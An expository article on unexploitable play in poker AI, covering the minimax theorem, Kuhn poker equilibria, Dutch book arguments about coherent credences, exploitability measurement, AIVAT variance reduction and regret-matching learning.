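# Unexploitable Play in Poker AI and Unexploitable Belief

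## Guaranteed results in games, and beliefs read as bets

A strategy in a two-player game is unexploitable when no opponent, however well informed, can push its average result below the best figure that any strategy could guarantee. Researchers judge poker programs by how close they come to that standard. Philosophers and statisticians apply a similar test to beliefs. They treat a person's degrees of belief as prices for bets and look for a set of bets at those prices that would make the person lose money whatever happens. Both tests raise the question of what it shows about a player or a reasoner that nobody can take money from them. The answer depends on which opponents are considered and what counts as taking money, and both are easier to define in games.

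### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table of payoffs to one side describes the whole game. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, uses a penalty kick as an example. The kicker shoots right, middle or left, and the goalkeeper must choose one of the same three before seeing where the ball goes. The table's entries are goals per ten kicks, which Forgó made up but kept realistic.

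| | Keeper right | Keeper middle | Keeper left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicker right | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Kicker middle | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Kicker left | 9 | 8 | 5 |

A pure strategy is one definite choice. A kicker who always shoots right scores at least 5 times in 10, the most any pure strategy can guarantee. A keeper who always stays in the middle concedes at most 8 in 10, and no other pure strategy guarantees fewer. Because of the gap between 5 and 8, no pair of pure strategies is stable: at least one player would do better by switching if they knew the other's choice.

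A mixed strategy, meaning a random choice with fixed probabilities, closes the gap. Suppose the kicker shoots right with probability 5/12, middle with 1/6 and left with 5/12. If the keeper dives right, the kicker averages 5 × 5/12 + 8 × 1/6 + 9 × 5/12, or about 7.17 goals in ten. The average is the same if the keeper stays in the middle or dives left. The kicker could announce these probabilities beforehand without lowering the average, as long as the direction drawn for each kick stays secret. By using the same three probabilities, the keeper can hold any kicker to 7.17, wherever the kicker shoots.

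Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), proved that the two guarantees meet in this way in every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many pure strategies. Write $x$ and $y$ for the players' mixed strategies and $A$ for the table of payoffs to the first player. The minimax theorem is then

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \; x^{\top} A y \;=\; v .$$

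The left side is the most the first player can guarantee, and the middle expression is the lowest ceiling the second player can impose. Their common value $v$ is the game value. The equality was not obvious. According to Forgó, the French mathematician Émile Borel, who first saw the importance of mixed strategies, tried to prove it, failed, and came to doubt it.

A Nash equilibrium, which John Nash defined in 1950 for any number of players, is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least the game value. At equilibrium, the second player's strategy is a best response, meaning that it earns the most possible against the first player's strategy. Because the first player loses whatever the second player earns, any other reply leaves the first player with at least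 the equilibrium payoff. The same reasoning guarantees the second player at least their own equilibrium payoff, so the first player cannot guarantee more, and the first player's equilibrium payoff must be the game value $v$.

The argument uses the zero-sum condition at one step, to show that an opponent's mistake can never hurt the player who sticks to equilibrium. With a third player, or in a game where both sides can lose together, someone can depart from equilibrium and hurt the others as well as themselves, so the guarantee no longer holds in general. Even in a two-player zero-sum game, it covers only the average over many plays, and the guaranteed amount, $v$, may well be negative.

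### Kuhn poker

In poker, a player knows its own cards and the betting so far, but not the opponent's cards. An information set contains all the game situations that the player cannot tell apart when it must act. A strategy assigns probabilities to actions at each information set, so it cannot make bluffing depend on whether the opponent actually has a weak hand.

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) gives the standard small example. The deck is a jack (J), a queen (Q) and a king (K), with the king highest. Each player puts an ante of 1 into the pot and draws one card, and the third card stays hidden. The only bet allowed is 1. A player who declines to bet checks. A player facing a bet can call by matching it or fold by giving up the pot. There are five possible betting sequences.

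| First player | Second player | First player again | Payoff to first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| checks | checks | | 1 to the higher card |
| checks | bets | folds | −1 |
| checks | bets | calls | 2 to the higher card |
| bets | folds | | +1 |
| bets | calls | | 2 to the higher card |

Each player has six information sets. The first player's are the three possible cards at the opening and the same three cards after checking and facing a bet. The second player's are the three cards after a check and the three cards after a bet. Each information set contains two situations, since the opponent holds one of the two remaining cards. The first player has 27 pure strategies and the second has 64.

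Common sense rules out most of them. Nobody should call with J, which cannot win a showdown, or fold K, which cannot lose one. The first player has no reason to open with a bet on Q, because a sensible opponent would fold J and call with K. Checking and then calling loses the same amount to K and sometimes catches J in a bluff. Kuhn showed that no equilibrium uses the discarded strategies, and that the remaining equilibria have a simple form in which the first player may choose any $a$ between 0 and 1/3.

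| Card | First player, opening | First player, facing a bet | Second player, after a check | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | bets with probability $a$ | folds | bets with probability 1/3 | folds |
| Q | checks | calls with probability $a$ + 1/3 | checks | calls with probability 1/3 |
| K | bets with probability 3$a$ | calls | bets | calls |

The first player thus has a family of equilibrium strategies, while the second player has exactly one. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) checked forty of the first player's strategies numerically and found that the players could gain at most about 10⁻¹⁶ by deviating, which is rounding error.

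A short calculation confirms the ratio of one bluff to three honest bets. Suppose $a$ is above zero and the second player holds Q and faces a bet. The first player is equally likely to have been dealt J or K, but bets three times as often with K, so after the bet the chances are 1/4 for J and 3/4 for K. Calling wins 2 against J and loses 2 against K, for an average of 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −1. Folding also loses 1, so the second player's choice here can't hurt the first player. The second player would do better by calling if the ratio of bluffs to honest bets were higher, and by folding if it were lower.

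The first player's indifference between checking and betting with J, not the second player's own indifference, determines how often the second player calls. Checking J always loses 1. Betting it loses 2 if the opponent has K. If the opponent has Q, the bet wins 1 two times in three and loses 2 one time in three, which averages to zero. The opponent is equally likely to have K or Q, so betting J also loses 1 on average.

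We can calculate the game value by setting $a$ = 0, so that the first player always checks at the opening, and having both players follow the table. The six deals are equally likely.

| First player's card | Second player's card | Average payoff to first player |
|---|---|---|
| J | Q | −1 |
| J | K | −1 |
| Q | J | +2/3 |
| Q | K | −4/3 |
| K | J | +4/3 |
| K | Q | +1 |

For example, when the first player holds Q and the second holds J, the second player bluffs one time in three. The first player calls a third of those bluffs, winning 2, and folds to the rest, losing 1, which averages to zero. The other two thirds of the time, both players check and the first player wins 1, so the average for this deal is 2/3. The averages for the six possible deals add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18.

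In Kuhn poker, a first player who plays perfectly still loses 1/18 of an ante (about 0.056) per hand on average against a perfect opponent. Kuhn attributed this to having to take the initiative. The loss depends on the stakes. If the bet is exactly twice the ante, the first player stops bluffing and the game value is zero. Statements of the equilibrium guarantee sometimes leave out the disadvantage of a seat. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) write in *AlphaExploitem* that equilibrium play guarantees a nonnegative expected return against any opponent. This is true for a player who alternates between the two seats, because +1/18 and −1/18 cancel, but false for one who always acts first in Kuhn poker.

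The guarantee also has a drawback, which is that an equilibrium first player gains nothing when the second player bluffs too often. Suppose the second player bluffs with every J instead of one in three. Against the strategy with $a$ = 0, the average in the deal of Q against J falls from 2/3 to 0, but the average for K against J rises from 4/3 to 2, so the total stays the same. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, state more generally that an equilibrium first player loses 1/18 per hand whatever the second player does, so long as the second player avoids the crude errors that Kuhn removed. To profit from the excess bluffing, the first player has to leave equilibrium and call more often, which may open it to losses. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the opponent's game value a best-responding opponent can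 win against it.

### Credences as prices, and the Dutch book

The test for beliefs starts by treating them as bets. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the betting reading, on which having a credence of $p$ in a claim means regarding $p$ dollars as the fair price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Someone with that credence is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. The Dutch book argument, which uses this reading, goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s.

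A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair at a person's own prices, that together are certain to lose that person money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. Somebody has credence 0.51 in a claim and also 0.51 in its negation, so they will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and 51 cents for one that pays a dollar if it is false. Each ticket looks fair to them, since a 0.51 chance of a dollar is worth 51 cents. But the two tickets together cost 1.02 dollars and pay one dollar whether or not the claim is true. If both credences had been 0.49, the bettor would have bought the two tickets for 98 cents and collected the dollar.

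Only prices that add up to one are safe here, and that is a law of probability. The Dutch book theorem extends the point to the other basic laws. If someone's prices violate any of them, some set of bets at those prices guarantees that person a loss. This alone is no reason to obey the laws, because it doesn't show that obeying them prevents a guaranteed loss. Hájek makes the comparison that everyone who violates a given rule will eventually die, which doesn't support the rule because those who follow it die too. The converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, completes the argument by showing that prices that obey the laws of probability admit no Dutch book.

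*Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) combines the two results in one statement. For any finite list of gambles that a person accepts, where accepting two gambles means accepting their sum, either some combination of them loses in every possible state of the world, or there is a probability distribution under which none of them has a negative expected value. Both cannot hold, because gambles with nonnegative expectations cannot add up to one that loses everywhere. It is harder to prove that one of the two must hold, which follows from a theorem about separating sets by a plane. Linear separation of this kind also suffices to prove the minimax theorem, as Forgó notes, so the two tests are similar in their mathematics as well as their wording. *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (Nau and McCardle, 1990) had already applied the ban on sure losses to games.

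It is less clear why avoiding a Dutch book counts in a reasoner's favour. Taken literally, the threat is weak, because people can refuse to bet. The price someone will pay for a bet also may not reflect what they believe. Hájek gives the example of a person who accepts bad odds because they need one more dollar for the bus home. The longer entry with the same title in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a bookie could take the opposite side of every bet and give the incoherent person a sure gain. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded the incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and on that view the lost money is a symptom of it.

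Consistent beliefs can also be inaccurate. Suppose someone prices heads at 90 cents and tails at 10 cents for a fair coin. These prices obey the laws of probability, and no set of bets on the toss guarantees a profit against that person. But a bettor who repeatedly sells them the ticket on heads makes an average of 40 cents per toss. A poker player with a comparable weakness would count as badly exploitable.

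In another respect, the classical test is too strict. The laws of probability require certainty about every logical truth, including those that nobody has worked out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, and a bookie needs only to compute the digit to run a Dutch book against anyone who is less sure. The paper's remedy, logical induction, restricts the reasoner's opponents to betting strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently.

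A poker strategy is unexploitable if no opponent, even one who knows the whole strategy, can hold its expected winnings below the game value. A reasoner's beliefs are unexploitable if no bettor of a stated kind, trading at the reasoner's own prices, can secure a certain profit. Versions of this standard for reasoners who learn over time instead require that no such bettor can secure a profit that grows without limit while the possible losses stay bounded.

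## How exploitability is measured

Measuring how far a strategy falls short of the equilibrium guarantee takes a little notation. Write $u_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ for the first player's average payoff when the players use the strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and $u_2$ for the second player's, which is the same number with the opposite sign. If $v$ is the game value to the first player, the exploitability of the second player's strategy is

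$$\varepsilon(\sigma_2) \;=\; \max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2) \;-\; v .$$

The maximum is what a best response earns. The second player's own game value is $-v$, so for the first player's strategy the formula becomes $\varepsilon(\sigma_1) = \max_{\sigma_2'} u_2(\sigma_1, \sigma_2') + v$. The sum of the two is NashConv:

$$\text{NashConv}(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \;=\; \max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1', \sigma_2) \;+\; \max_{\sigma_2'} u_2(\sigma_1, \sigma_2') .$$

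The game value cancels out of NashConv, so computing NashConv requires only two best responses. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that finding the game value is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy. NashConv is zero exactly when the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

A poker program has a strategy for each seat. If it alternates seats, a best-responding opponent wins half of NashConv per hand on average, and many papers call that half exploitability. For example, *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) reports the halved figure, while *NashDreamer* (2026) reports NashConv itself, so numbers from different papers can differ by a factor of two for the same play.

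Researchers usually measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where a game is one hand. In two-player Texas hold'em, one player posts the big blind and the other posts the small blind, which is half as large, before the betting starts. A program that always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, so its exploitability is 750 mbb/g. Players prefer big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), and 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/g. Professionals' rule of thumb is that a strong player should win at least 50 mbb/g, according to *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011).

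### Computing a best response

When an opponent's strategy is known and fixed, the opponent's choices are random events with known probabilities, like the deal, so only the other player has anything to decide. The calculation starts at the top of the game tree and multiplies the probabilities of the cards and of the opponent's actions to give each game situation a weight. Then it works back up from the ends of the tree. At a deal or an opponent's move, it adds up the weighted payoffs below. At each of the player's own information sets, it totals the weighted payoffs for each action and keeps the largest total. The player's choice must be the same throughout an information set because the player cannot see the opponent's cards.

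A second player in Kuhn poker might never bluff, always checking J after a check, but otherwise follow the equilibrium strategy, which includes calling a bet with Q one time in three. The first player's best response depends on their card.

| First player's card | Average after checking | Average after betting | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | −1 | −1 | either |
| Q | 0 | −1/2 | check, then fold to a bet |
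| K | 1 | 7/6 | bet |

The row for Q shows why the weights matter. If the first player checks Q and then faces a bet, the situation where the opponent holds J has weight zero, because this opponent never bets J. The opponent must hold K, so the first player folds, losing 1 instead of the 2 lost by calling. If the opponent holds J, both players check and the first player wins 1. The average for checking is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Betting Q instead wins 1 from J and loses 2 to K, for an average of −1/2.

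With K, checking wins 1, because an opponent with J or Q checks too. Betting wins 1 against J and an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 against Q, which gives 7/6 overall. With J, checking and betting both lose 1 on average, as they do at equilibrium.

The three cards are equally likely, so the best response earns (−1 + 0 + 7/6)/3 = 1/18 of an ante per hand. The game's value to the first player is −1/18, so the exploitability of never bluffing is 1/18 − (−1/18) = 1/9 of an ante per hand. If the same program plays an equilibrium strategy in the first seat, its NashConv is also 1/9, and its average exploitability over both seats is 1/18.

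All of the gain comes from Q. At equilibrium the first player averages −1 with J, −1/3 with Q and 7/6 with K. Against the player who never bluffs, the averages for J and K stay the same, but the average for Q rises to zero because the first player no longer has to put in chips to call possible bluffs.

Computing a best response takes a single pass of this kind, as *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) notes, while algorithms that solve for an equilibrium typically make many. Modern computers can compute a best response exactly for fairly large games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released code that does this for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets each, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. Each evaluation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. If the strategy is a neural network,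 the evaluator first has to query the network at every information set and record the probabilities, which is how *NashDreamer* obtains its exact figures.

### Limit and no-limit hold'em

In heads-up (two-player) limit Texas hold'em, bets have fixed sizes. Each player holds two private cards, and five public cards appear over four betting rounds. Johanson and colleagues estimated that the game has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states and that visiting each one would take ten years at three billion states per second. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) later gave a count of 3.16 × 10¹⁷, which would still take more than three years at that speed. The 2011 paper got the exact answer in about a day by reorganising the calculation in four ways.

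- It walks the tree of public events (bets and public cards) and handles all of a player's possible hands, up to 1,326 of them, together at each point. This avoids looking up the opponent's strategy again for every hand, and the authors estimated a 110-fold speed-up.
- At a showdown, only the ranking of the two hands matters. The program sorts the hands by strength and sweeps through them once, keeping running totals of the probability of weaker and stronger opposing hands, instead of comparing every pair. It then corrects for hands that share a card. This step was 7.7 times faster than comparing pairs.
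- Many deals differ only in which suit is which. Treating them as one shrinks the public tree by a factor of 21.5, provided that the strategy also treats them alike.
- The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each. That is 76 days for one processor and just over a day for 72.

These savings don't make it practical to calculate exploitability exactly in no-limit hold'em, where a player may bet almost any whole number of chips up to their entire stack. Johanson counted 6.3 × 10¹⁶⁴ states in the version that the Annual Computer Poker Competition had used since 2010. The first three savings multiply to a factor of about 18,000, but this version is around 10¹⁴⁷ times larger than limit hold'em. Researchers therefore have only lower bounds on the exploitability of full-size no-limit programs. They get these bounds by searching for an opponent that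 beats the program and recording how much it wins.

A program's measured exploitability also depends on which game the calculation uses. Limit programs of that period came from solving an abstraction, a smaller game that groups similar hands together. Johanson and colleagues tracked two such programs as the solving algorithm ran. The programs' exploitability in the abstraction kept falling, but in real hold'em it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, much as a statistical model can overfit its training data.

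### Expected-value mistakes and frequency mistakes

A second player who never bluffs can be exploited for 1/9 of an ante per hand, but an equilibrium first player wins nothing extra from this weakness. In the equilibrium with $a$ = 0, the first player always checks and then calls with Q one time in three. With J the first player loses 1. With Q the first player wins 1 against J and loses 4/3 on average against K, for an overall average of −1/6. With K the first player wins 1. The average across all three cards is (−1 − 1/6 + 1)/3 = −1/18, exactly the game value. Every other equilibrium first player gets the same average, because each calls just often enough to make the second player indifferent between bluffing with J and checking it.

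*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes expected-value mistakes from frequency mistakes. An expected-value mistake is an action that is never part of equilibrium play and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is taking an equilibrium action too often or too rarely. Only frequency mistakes are possible in rock-paper-scissors. Someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who notices and plays paper.

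Never bluffing with J is a frequency mistake, since the equilibrium strategy already checks J two times in three. Checking K after a check is an expected-value mistake. Every equilibrium first player calls with Q at least a third of the time, so a second player who fails to bet K misses at least 1/3 of an ante on average when the deal is Q against K, or at least 1/18 of an ante per hand. An equilibrium opponent gains from mistakes like this without having to detect them, but only if play reaches the situation where they occur. Calling a bet with J is a terrible play, but it loses nothing against a first player who never opens with a bet.

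Caen and colleagues built twelve opponents that make only frequency mistakes in Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and two betting rounds. They started from a computed equilibrium and changed its probabilities only where it mixes between actions. The resulting opponents had exploitabilities from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds per hand. Over 9,000 hands against each, the equilibrium strategy averaged between −0.05 and +0.04 big blinds per hand, about what it scored against itself. It won 0.02 per hand against the most exploitable opponent, a wildly aggressive player, while a program trained to adapt won 0.84.

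In the benchmark of Provost and colleagues, programs, including language models, play no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a close approximation to equilibrium that doesn't adjust to its opponents. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark therefore measures only expected-value mistakes. It doesn't measure even those in full. The benchmark's always-folding program lost 64.6 bb/100, while a best response would win 75 from it, presumably because GTO Wizard AI folds some weak hands before the other program can fold.

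So a program can draw with a near-perfect opponent, or beat a field of ordinary ones, and still be badly exploitable. Johanson and colleagues found this when they computed the exploitability of programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The middle column gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
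|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper narrowly beat Hyperborean.IRO, although Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by only 9 mbb/g, and PULPO was more than half as exploitable as a player who folds every hand.

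### Luck and the AIVAT correction

Match results are also noisy. In the no-limit simulations in *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. With that much variation, it takes about 260,000 hands to distinguish a professional's edge of 50 mbb/g from zero with 95% confidence. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than 9 bb/100, a huge margin by poker standards, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

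AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) removes much of the luck from each result. It uses a value function, which is any rule for estimating a position's worth. After each random event with known probabilities, it takes the estimate for the actual outcome, minus the average estimate over all possible outcomes, and subtracts this difference from the result. In Kuhn poker, suppose the estimates for the first player's three cards are the equilibrium averages of −1 for J, −1/3 for Q and 7/6 for K, whose mean is −1/18. If the first player draws K, AIVAT subtracts 7/6 + 1/18 = 11/9 from the result of that hand. It adds 17/18 after a J and 5/18 after a Q. These corrections average to zero over the three cards, whatever the estimates are. The corrected score therefore has the same expected value as the chips won, even with a poor value function, which only removes less of the noise.

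AIVAT corrects for the program's own random choices as well as the deal, because the evaluators know the program's strategy and therefore the probability of each choice. It also averages over the other private hands the program could have held after the same betting, since the opponent couldn't see the difference and would have acted the same way. Burch and colleagues found that these corrections together cut the standard deviation from 26 chips to 8, with a big blind of 2 chips, so about a tenth as many hands would be needed for the same precision.

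The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes that the value function was fixed before anyone looked at the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, violated this assumption using 10,000 hands that the six-player program Pluribus had played against professionals. They tuned a value function on those hands to minimize the variance, and AIVAT then estimated that all fourteen players, including Pluribus, had won more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. Earlier, proper use of AIVAT on the same match had shown that Pluribus outplayed the humans despite losing chips overall.

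### Average results and worst cases

Removing the luck from a match gives a better estimate of how a program does against that opponent, but doesn't measure its exploitability. A program with an exploitability of 135 mbb/g loses at most that much per hand on average to any opponent, if the seats alternate. A match can establish only a lower bound on exploitability. If an opponent wins 50 mbb/g from a program, the program's exploitability is at least 50 mbb/g, but if the program wins, the result doesn't show how much it could lose to a different opponent.

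A player's average result depends on which opponents it faces. Programs can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so adding or removing an entrant can reorder a ranking. Rudolph and colleagues observe that in many settings nobody knows the distribution of opponents a player will face, or whether there is one, and measuring exploitability doesn't require it. They add that in complex games, strategies with low exploitability tend to win reliably in practice.

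For someone who knows which opponents they will face, average winnings against those opponents may be the right thing to maximise. PULPO's design accepted higher exploitability to win more from weak opponents, and the program won the 2010 event that ranked programs by total winnings. Winning more and being hard to exploit can also conflict within one program. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) evolved game-playing code by selecting for match results, and measured exploitability only afterwards. One evolved component guessed the opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's actions. Switching it on raised exploitability in Leduc from 0.91 to 1.21, which the paper attributes to deceptive opponents being able to take advantage of such guesses.

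A worst-case measure does not account for how hard the winning strategy is to find. In an example from Timbers and colleagues, a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns every game.

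## Learning by regret, and the equilibria it reaches

A best-response calculation measures how exploitable a strategy is, but doesn't show how to find a better one. Poker researchers usually do that by having a program play against itself many times and shift towards actions that would have done better so far. Regret is how much better those actions would have done.

Suppose a player repeats a game for $T$ rounds, using the mixed strategy $x_t$ in round $t$ while the opponent uses $y_t$. If $u$ is the player's expected payoff, the player's average regret is

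$$\max_a \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,u(a, y_t) - u(x_t, y_t)\,\big].$$

The first term is what the player would have earned by choosing the same action $a$ in every round, with the opponents' moves unchanged. Game theorists call this kind of regret external regret to distinguish it from other kinds. A learning rule has the no-regret property if its average regret falls to zero or below in the long run, whatever the opponents do. Total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, credit the first such rules to David Blackwell in 1956 and James Hannan in 1957.

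### Regret matching

Hart and Mas-Colell's rule with this property is simple enough to run by hand. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the actions played. In the next round, the player ignores actions with negative totals and chooses among the others with probabilities proportional to their totals. If no total is positive, the player can choose any action.

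*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) works through two rounds of rock-paper-scissors for a dollar. The learner first plays rock against paper and loses a dollar. Playing paper would have drawn, which is $1 better, and playing scissors would have won, which is $2 better. The learner next plays scissors and loses to rock.

| Round | Learner | Opponent | Regrets for rock, paper, scissors | Running totals | Next mix |
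|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | scissors | rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |

A learner that always played the action with the highest total would lose every round to an opponent who did the same arithmetic. It would average −1, while at least one fixed action would have averaged zero or better, because the payoffs of the three actions always add up to zero. Its average regret would therefore never fall below 1.

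This simpler rule is essentially fictitious play, an older method in which each player makes a best response to the opponent's past average. It can fail even when the opponent isn't trying to beat it. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives a game in which two players earn something only if they choose the same action. If they start out mismatched, they switch at the same moments and never match, and each player's average regret stays at 0.58 or more.

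Choosing in proportion to the totals avoids the problem. After the first round above, the learner plays paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. Against rock, this mix earns −1/3 on average, so the expected regret is 4/3 for paper and −2/3 for scissors. If we multiply these by the running totals of 1 and 2 and add the results, we get 4/3 − 4/3 = 0. The sum is zero whatever the opponent plays, and in every other game too, because a player's regrets always average to zero under the player's own mix.

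The cancellation limits how fast regret can grow. Let $R_t$ be the list of running totals after $t$ rounds, with negative ones replaced by zero, and let $r_{t+1}$ be the regrets from the next round. Then

$$\|R_{t+1}\|^2 \;\le\; \|R_t\|^2 + 2\,R_t \cdot r_{t+1} + \|r_{t+1}\|^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The middle term is zero on average, so the expected sum of squares grows by no more than a fixed amount per round. In rock-paper-scissors that amount is at most 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, so the expected total regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{5T}$. After 10,000 rounds this is about 224 dollars, or 2.2 cents per round.

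*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) bounds average regret by $\Delta\sqrt{|A|}/\sqrt{T}$ for a player with $|A|$ actions and payoffs that span a range $\Delta$. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that no rule can guarantee a faster rate in general. Even against opponents who draw their moves from a fixed mix, chance alone produces errors of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

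### One learner against any opponent

An opponent who understands regret matching can compute the learner's next mix and exploit its bias, but the bound above limits how much that opponent can expect to win. Against the mix 0, 1/3, 2/3, the opponent can play rock and win a third of a dollar on average. Over 10,000 rounds, though, the opponent's expected winnings can't exceed 224 dollars. Neller and Lanctot, who warn of this exploitation and recommend the rule only for self-play, are therefore too pessimistic.

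The same protection exists in every two-player zero-sum game. Whatever the opponent did, the best fixed action would have earned at least the game value $v$ against the opponent's average strategy. A learner whose average regret is $e$ therefore averages at least $v - e$. In the long run, a no-regret learner matches the equilibrium guarantee without computing an equilibrium, and it can also profit from some of the opponent's weaknesses. In one of Neller and Lanctot's examples, the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Always playing paper earns an average of 10 cents per round, and a no-regret learner approaches at least that much, while an equilibrium player averages zero.

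The no-regret property does not guarantee that a learner will do as well as a strategy that reacts to what the opponent does. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in rotation, every fixed action averages zero. A learner who chooses at random then has no regret in the long run, although anyone who noticed the pattern could win a dollar every round.

Regret also leaves out how the opponent would have responded to different play. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players who cooperate earn 3 each, two who defect earn 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Someone who always cooperates with it earns 3 per round but has an average regret of 2, because defecting against the same moves would have earned 5. But tit for tat would have responded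 to constant defection by defecting, so the defector would have earned 5 once and 1 per round after that. A no-regret learner can't keep cooperating with tit for tat, even though cooperating earns more.

### Why two learners reach equilibrium in a zero-sum game

When both players in a two-player zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be the averages of the strategies they used, let $u$ be the payoff to the first player, and let $\bar{u}$ be the average of $u(x_t, y_t)$ over all rounds. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against $y_1, \dots, y_T$ as it does against $\bar{y}$, so the two average regrets are

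$$e_1 = \max_x u(x, \bar{y}) - \bar{u}, \qquad e_2 = \bar{u} - \min_y u(\bar{x}, y).$$

Adding them cancels $\bar{u}$:

$$\max_x u(x, \bar{y}) - \min_y u(\bar{x}, y) \;=\; e_1 + e_2 .$$

The left side is the NashConv of the two averages, which is the sum of the two players' gains from switching to a best response. Neither gain can be negative, so neither can exceed $e_1 + e_2$. The averages therefore form an $(e_1 + e_2)$-equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues state the result for two regrets below $\varepsilon$, which give a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

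*Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013) notes that this argument also proves von Neumann's minimax theorem. The left side is never smaller than the gap between $\min_y \max_x u$ and $\max_x \min_y u$. Two no-regret learners can make the right side arbitrarily small, so the gap must be zero.

### Average strategies and latest strategies

The theorem doesn't cover the strategy a learner is currently using. Suppose two players both choose rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeat this cycle. Every round is a draw and each player's average is the equilibrium mix, so neither has any regret at the end of a cycle. But in every round, each player is using a pure strategy that would lose a dollar to a best response.

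Relying on the average strategy instead of the latest one has practical drawbacks. To compute the average, a program has to store a second copy of its strategy. If the strategy is a neural network, it may be impossible to average the outputs, as Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*. Poor early strategies also stay in the average and slow its progress.

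Cai and colleagues tested regret matching⁺, a variant common in poker solvers that resets negative regret totals to zero after every round. Their test game has three actions per player, payoffs between −4 and 3, and a single equilibrium. After 100,000 rounds, the latest strategies still had a NashConv of around 0.1. The result was similar when the players took turns updating or used the last payoffs to predict the next ones, but the latest strategies converged when the players did both.

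They also proved that regret matching⁺ converges if the game has a strict equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the only best response to the other's. Such an equilibrium never involves mixing, so the result is little help in games that require bluffing. They proved convergence for modified versions of the rule in general zero-sum games played from a single payoff table. These versions keep the running totals away from zero, where a small change can cause a large swing in the strategy. With occasional restarts, the convergence is linear, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

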